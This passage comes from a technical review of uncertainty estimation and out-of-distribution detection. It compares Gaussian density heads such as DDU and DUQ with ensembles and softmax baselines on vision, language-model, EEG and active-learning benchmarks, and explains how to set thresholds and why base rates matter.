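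Two changes improved the scores. The first was to compute a distance for each generated token and average the distances, instead of averaging the hidden states. The second was to fit the Gaussian only to tokens from correct answers, which gained 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one. Middle layers usually worked best. A linear regression trained to predict answer quality from the relative distances at all layers removed the need to choose one.

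The table shows results on that scale for Llama. "Sampling" is the best of several methods that generate five answers and measure how much they differ. SAPLMA is a small classifier trained on hidden states to recognise false answers.

| Dataset | Answer probability | Sampling | SAPLMA | Density regression | Density and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
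| CoQA (reading) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

On the first three datasets, which have short answers, the model's own probability worked better than density. Sampling was slightly better than answer probability on TriviaQA and CoQA but worse on SciQ. Density did better on mathematics and multiple choice, but SAPLMA came close on both, so much of the gain may come from training on labelled answers rather than from the Gaussian. On summaries of CNN articles, perplexity scored 0.24 for factual consistency and the combined density method scored 0.02. When Vazhentsev and colleagues checked individual claims written by Mistral 7B, a probability-based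 score also beat density, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.65. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.75.

The density methods added only 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate an answer, while sampling added 315% to 700%. But the density methods perform worse when the task changes. When the regression had no training data from TruthfulQA, the combined score's performance on that dataset fell from 0.35 to 0.12, below the 0.28 of answer probability alone. A hybrid rule for combining the two scores reached 0.28.

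None of these models had more than 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. Hofmann and colleagues also point out that general-purpose language models train on such broad and often secret data that it is hard to say which prompts are OOD. A narrow reference set, such as a company's past support requests, avoids this problem.

### Choosing the settings without OOD data

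The evidence supports the following procedure, although nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Define the reference set. For a classifier, use the training features with their class labels. For generated text, use typical inputs to detect OOD prompts, or tokens from correct answers to detect false ones. Set part of the data aside.
2. Start with the features just before the classifier in a vision model. In a language model, compute a distance for each token at every layer.
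3. To compare layers for OOD detection, leave some classes or topics out of the Gaussian fit and measure how well each layer separates them from the rest. This is a fair test only if the network wasn't fine-tuned on the omitted classes, and it mainly represents near-OOD inputs. To detect false answers, compare layers on labelled answers.
4. If no layer clearly wins, standardise each layer's score with its mean and standard deviation on the data set aside, then average the scores.
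5. Compare the actual spread of feature lengths with the Gaussian formula above. Normalise if the actual spread is much larger. If it is similar, as in the "augreg" ViTs, leave the features alone.
6. Use a pooled covariance with shrinkage unless every class has many more examples than there are features. Müller and Hein note that attempts to fit separate Gaussians to ImageNet classes after training have so far failed.
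7. Check which familiar inputs the detector rejects. With 1,000 classes, about 50 test images per class and 5% of images rejected, random rejections would hit roughly 900 classes. SwinV2-B's rejections came from 634 classes before normalisation and 728 after it, so even the corrected covariance fitted some classes poorly.
8. Subtract a background distance if the features are frozen and near-OOD inputs are the main concern, and check the choice with the omitted classes from step 3. Otherwise keep the plain distance.

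## Testing the classifier and setting a threshold

A new head can improve one kind of decision and harm another, so the classifier needs several tests. The natural order is to test accuracy and calibration first, then selective prediction, OOD detection and gradual shift. Active learning comes last and needs testing only if the uncertainty score will choose which inputs people label. The baseline in every test is an ordinary softmax network with the same architecture and training budget.

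The tests require familiar data held out from training. This data is best split into three parts: one to choose settings, one to set the threshold and one to test the result. Using the same inputs for more than one of these purposes makes the classifier look better than it is.

### Accuracy and calibration

If a new head lowers accuracy on a frozen extractor, the head is the cause, because the features haven't changed. After joint training, the cause could be either the head or the extractor. Fitting a linear softmax layer to the new features helps to tell which. If this restores the accuracy, the features are still good enough for classification and the problem is in the head.

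DUQ can classify poorly when there are many classes. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports that DUQ reached 1.55% accuracy on the 200 bird species in CUB-200 and 12.88% on the 120 breeds in Stanford Dogs. Guessing would give 0.5% and 0.8%. An uncertainty score has little value when accuracy is this low.

Poor calibration is less serious because temperature scaling often corrects most of it. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, which compares 18 methods on ImageNet, temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation had much lower calibration error than the plain network but were no better at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. Calibration error that remains after scaling suggests the head's probabilities have the wrong shape, as in GDA with noisy labels.

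### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, the classifier rejects its most uncertain inputs, and the test measures accuracy on the rest. The usual summary is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of inputs rejected. This area depends heavily on the classifier's overall accuracy $a$. A score that ranks inputs at random has an expected area of $a$, and a score that ranks every error as more uncertain than every correct prediction has an area of $a(1 - \ln a)$. Between random and perfect ranking, the area ranges from 0.80 to 0.979 for a classifier with 80% accuracy, and from 0.95 to 0.999 for one with 95%. An area of 0.96 would therefore be very good at 80% accuracy but poor at 95%.

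Figures at a single operating point are easier to use. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) reports them for an ensemble of three vision transformers with 82.2% accuracy on ImageNet. When the ensemble classified only the 80% of images with the highest confidence, its error rate was 8.5%. To keep the error rate at 5%, it could classify at most 67.9% of images.

A distance score may fail this test even if the features are good, because it doesn't measure ambiguity. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, the Mahalanobis detector was the only method with an area below 0.91 on ImageNet. The remedy is to use softmax entropy, as DDU does. If entropy fails too, the class probabilities are poor, and a better distance measure won't improve them.

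### Near-OOD and far-OOD detection

Leaving out one class at a time provides near-OOD data without a second dataset. The network trains on the remaining classes, and the test measures whether the omitted class gets higher uncertainty scores. Far-OOD data has to come from another source, preferably one whose inputs could reach the classifier by mistake. Each OOD set should have its own AUROC, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.

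A low AUROC can be due to either the extractor or the head. A small classifier can help determine which, if it is trained on the features to separate familiar from OOD inputs and tested on other examples of both. If it succeeds, the features contain the difference and the head fails to use it. If it does no better than chance, feature collapse is the likely cause, and a new head probably won't help. This classifier is only for diagnosis, since it learns to recognise one particular OOD set.

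The labels used in training affect which differences the features retain. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) trained 160 networks on fetal ultrasound images, using eight uncertainty methods, four sets of labels and five seeds. For almost every method, networks trained to identify the scanner were best at detecting images from other hospitals, while those trained to identify the body part shown were by far the best at detecting other body parts in images from the original source.

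The scanner networks' scores were nevertheless less useful for deciding when the body-part classifier should decline to answer, perhaps because unfamiliar images can still be easy to classify. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend judging a score by OOD detection if it is used to monitor incoming data, and by selective prediction if it is used to refer difficult cases to a clinician.

### Gradual shift

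This test applies a corruption, such as blur or noise, at increasing strength and records the accuracy, the typical uncertainty score and the share of inputs rejected at a fixed threshold for each level. The score should rise as accuracy falls. If it doesn't, the extractor may be mapping damaged inputs to features like those of clean inputs, or the head may be ignoring the directions in which the features differ. If the score rises while accuracy holds, the head is reacting to changes that don't matter for the task, which will cause needless rejections.

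*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* applied this test to ImageNet at five levels. At the strongest level, accuracy fell below 25%, but every method except the Mahalanobis detector still ranked correct predictions above wrong ones about as well as before. On CIFAR-10, this ranking got worse as accuracy fell.

DDU detected mild corruption poorly. At the second level of corruption, which lowered accuracy by 27%, its density separated corrupted from clean ImageNet images with an AUROC of 0.675, the lowest of the 18 methods. The Mahalanobis detector did best, but it had been tuned on this level, and its advantage disappeared at the third.

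### Setting the threshold

A threshold needs only familiar data:

1. Compute the scores of $n$ held-out familiar inputs and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Choose the share $\alpha$ of familiar inputs that may be rejected.
3. Use the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Reject any new input that scores above it.

With 1,000 held-out inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 951st score. If the held-out inputs and future familiar inputs are independent draws from the same source, the expected false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, whatever the distribution of the scores. The rate for any one threshold varies around $\alpha$, typically by 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 held-out inputs and by 2 points with 100. The guarantee fails if the source changes, so a hospital that buys a new scanner needs a new threshold.

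The same calculation can give each input a p-value of $(k+1)/(n+1)$, where $k$ is the number of held-out scores at least as high as the input's. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) computes a p-value from the Mahalanobis distance at each layer and combines them with Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms. The paper reports a 2.82% improvement over the original Mahalanobis detector, without tuning on OOD data or perturbing inputs. Fisher's standard formula assumes that the p-values are independent, but those from layers of one network aren't, so the combined score needs its own threshold from held-out data.

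### Why the theoretical threshold fails

If the features are Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, a formula could set the threshold without held-out data. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar input to its own class then follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. For 512 features, this distribution has a mean of 512, a standard deviation of 32 and a 95th percentile of about 566.

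Estimating the covariance is enough to make the threshold of 566 useless. With 5,000 training examples per class and a separate covariance for each class, the average squared distance for new inputs from familiar classes is about 571, even if the features are exactly Gaussian. More than half of these inputs would exceed the threshold.

In many networks, real features also have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Müller and Hein compared the quantiles of centred features with Gaussian ones and found strong deviations for the transformers SwinV2-B and DeiT3, but not for a ViT with "augreg" training. Suppose each input's distance from its class mean is also multiplied by a random factor with a standard deviation of 10%. With 512 features and a known covariance, the 95th percentile of the squared distance then rises to about 700, and the theoretical threshold rejects about 30% of familiar inputs.

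Some departures from the chi-squared model lower the scores. A detector usually takes the distance to the nearest class, which can't exceed the distance to the correct one, and jitter or shrinkage reduces distances along directions with little variance. These effects won't generally cancel the ones that raise the scores. The chi-squared value is still a useful check on the Gaussian fit, since a large discrepancy on held-out data suggests a problem with the covariance or the features.

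### The base-rate problem

A detector with good test results can still be wrong in most of its alarms if OOD inputs are rare. Suppose that 1% of inputs are OOD and that the detector catches 95% of them, with false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. Among 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and 95 of these raise an alarm. The other 9,900 are familiar and raise 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are correct, or 16%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, the detector catches a share $r$ of them and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of correct alarms is

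$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Benchmarks often use equal numbers of familiar and OOD inputs, and at that ratio 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio, so it can't be used to detect this problem.

The detector in this example is also unusually good. If the scores of familiar and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with equal variance, a detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs while flagging 5% of familiar ones has an AUROC of 0.99. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would catch only about 32% of OOD inputs at that false-alarm rate, and about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

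Raising the threshold increases the share of alarms that are correct, but the detector misses more OOD inputs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches 83% of OOD inputs, and 46% of its alarms are correct. The right threshold depends on how harmful a missed input is and how many alarms people can review. A false alarm can still be useful, because the classifier may have misclassified that familiar input. The true share of OOD inputs is usually unknown before deployment, but reviewing a random sample of alarms gives a direct estimate of how many are correct.

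### The probly benchmark

The November 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues is the broadest recent comparison of these heads. They trained ResNet-18s from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and fine-tuned ResNet-50s from standard pretrained weights on ImageNet for 20 epochs. They ran each method with three seeds. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set was CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD score is an average over handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The ImageNet OOD sets are those introduced at the start.

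The table gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve ("selective") and the AUROCs. The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the ensemble but a different uncertainty score. It takes the lowest and highest probability the networks give to each class and measures how much the entropy could vary within those ranges.

| Method | CIFAR-10 selective | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet selective | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
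|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Plain, temperature-scaled | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| DDU | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| DUQ | 0.992 | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| VBLL, discriminative | 0.994 | 0.812 | 0.861 | 0.917 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
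| Ensemble of ten | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

On CIFAR-10, DDU matched the ensemble at OOD detection, while DUQ, SNGP and VBLL did worse than the plain network. With the credal score, however, the same ten-network ensemble beat DDU by about 0.02 on both near-OOD and far-OOD data.

On ImageNet, DDU scored 0.019 higher than the plain network on far-OOD data but 0.096 lower on near-OOD data. Temperature scaling improved far-OOD detection slightly more, by 0.024, and also improved near-OOD detection. Its lower selective score is not a serious problem, because a user can still rank familiar inputs by the unscaled entropy.

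The benchmark ranks inputs by softmax entropy when it scores DDU on selective classification, so those scores don't test DDU's density. The near-OOD result does test it, and the failure there may come from two problems described earlier, singular class covariances and features unrelated to the classes. The comparison includes neither the relative Mahalanobis distance nor normalised features, so it doesn't show how well the best Gaussian heads would do.

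The choice of score may also have lowered the results of SNGP and VBLL. For OOD detection, Hofman and colleagues measured how much 100 sampled predictions disagree, while SNGP's original experiments used a score based on the size of the logits. In VBLL, a large training set can make the last-layer posterior so narrow that the samples hardly differ. When Hofman and colleagues replaced the entropy-based measure of disagreement with one based on the most likely class in an ablation, SNGP's AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.847 to 0.563.

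The near-OOD average for ImageNet combines two sets with very different results. The ensemble had an AUROC of 0.717 on SSB-hard and 0.849 on NINCO. Its AUROC on NINCO was higher than on either far-OOD set (0.825 on textures and 0.815 on iNaturalist), so the labels "near" and "far" don't reliably indicate which set is harder for a given network.

### Limits of the comparison

Fine-tuning from standard weights affects several of the ImageNet results. DDU and SNGP rely on a distance constraint during training, but their networks started from weights trained without one. The ensemble members all started from the same weights and differ only through the randomness of fine-tuning, so they are probably too similar to show how well an ensemble can perform.

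Hofman and colleagues report no ImageNet result for DUQ. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* had also left DUQ out of its ImageNet experiments because of memory and stability problems. Hofman and colleagues ran only the discriminative form of VBLL, so their benchmark provides no evidence on its Gaussian discriminant form. Most of their settings came from the original papers and may suit some methods better than others.

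Hofman and colleagues recommend ensembles for all-round use and DDU where efficiency matters. Their CIFAR-10 results support the advice about DDU, but their ImageNet results don't, at least for near-OOD data. Method rankings often change between these datasets. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, they differed substantially on 9 of 13 tasks.

### A test on brain signals

In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) tested several of the same methods on networks that classify which movement a person is making or imagining from electrical signals on the scalp. For each person, they left out each of the four classes in turn and measured how well the uncertainty score detected it. The table gives the median AUROC for three datasets. The nearest-neighbour score uses feature vectors scaled to length 1.

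| Method | BNCI2014 (9 people) | Schirrmeister2017 (12) | Stieger2021 (62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| DDU | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| DUQ | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.472 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |

DDU and DUQ were close to chance on all three datasets and significantly worse than the other methods overall. Mulder and colleagues found that the other methods' OOD detection was better where classification was better, but they found no such relationship for DDU and DUQ. The features don't fully explain DDU's poor results. On Stieger2021, the nearest-neighbour score used the same extractor and reached 0.632, so the Gaussian fit must have lost useful information. On Schirrmeister2017, however, the nearest-neighbour score was also at chance.

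Mulder and colleagues didn't implement either method quite as designed. They normalized only one layer of the extractor for DDU, and trained the DUQ head on a frozen softmax network. The datasets are also small. BNCI2014 has only about 108 training examples per class and person, which is very few for estimating a separate covariance for each class. The results are still a useful warning, because someone with a small dataset and an existing network would face much the same conditions.

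### Active learning

In an active-learning test, the essential comparison is with the same classifier trained on randomly chosen inputs. If random choice does better, the score is selecting uninformative inputs. If the classifier does badly even with random choice, it can't learn from so few labels, and the test is a poor measure of the score.

Hofman and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets, a 26-class set that describes capital letters by numerical features and a synthetic set with five classes. The table gives accuracy averaged over all rounds of labelling. Where a cell has two figures, the first comes from the method's epistemic score and the second from its total uncertainty or the closest substitute. Margin sampling chooses inputs whose two most likely classes have similar probabilities.

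| Method | Letters | Synthetic | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, random choice | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Plain, margin sampling | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| DDU | 0.943 / 0.956 | 0.693 / 0.839 | 0.814 / 0.819 |
| DUQ | 0.202 | 0.803 | 0.824 |
| SNGP | 0.286 / 0.241 | 0.649 / 0.667 | 0.739 |
| VBLL | 0.934 / 0.947 | 0.818 / 0.779 | 0.824 / 0.822 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.960 / 0.959 | 0.783 / 0.857 | 0.843 / 0.843 |

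On CIFAR-10, DUQ and VBLL beat the plain network with margin sampling and came closer to the ensemble than the other single networks compared here. Most of the ensemble's lead came from better predictions, since even with random sampling it matched the plain network with margin sampling.

DUQ averaged only 20% accuracy on the letters. Its choice of examples can't explain a result that low, because the plain network reached 93% with randomly chosen examples, so the DUQ classifier itself must have failed to learn. The 26 classes may be part of the cause, since DUQ has done poorly with many classes before, but SNGP failed on the letters too. The benchmark also used DUQ's length scale for CIFAR-10, 0.1, which may not suit this data.

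On the synthetic data, every method in the table except margin sampling did worse than random choice. DDU's density did much worse than its total score, the opposite of its result on the pool full of ambiguous digits. Choosing low-density inputs favours unusual ones, which helps when most uncertain inputs are ambiguous, but here labels near the class boundaries seem to have been more useful. The number of labels is unclear, because the benchmark's main text gives a budget of 11,000 for this dataset and its appendix gives 1,600. Unusual inputs may be a poorer choice when labels are very scarce, so this use of density is worth testing at the planned budget.
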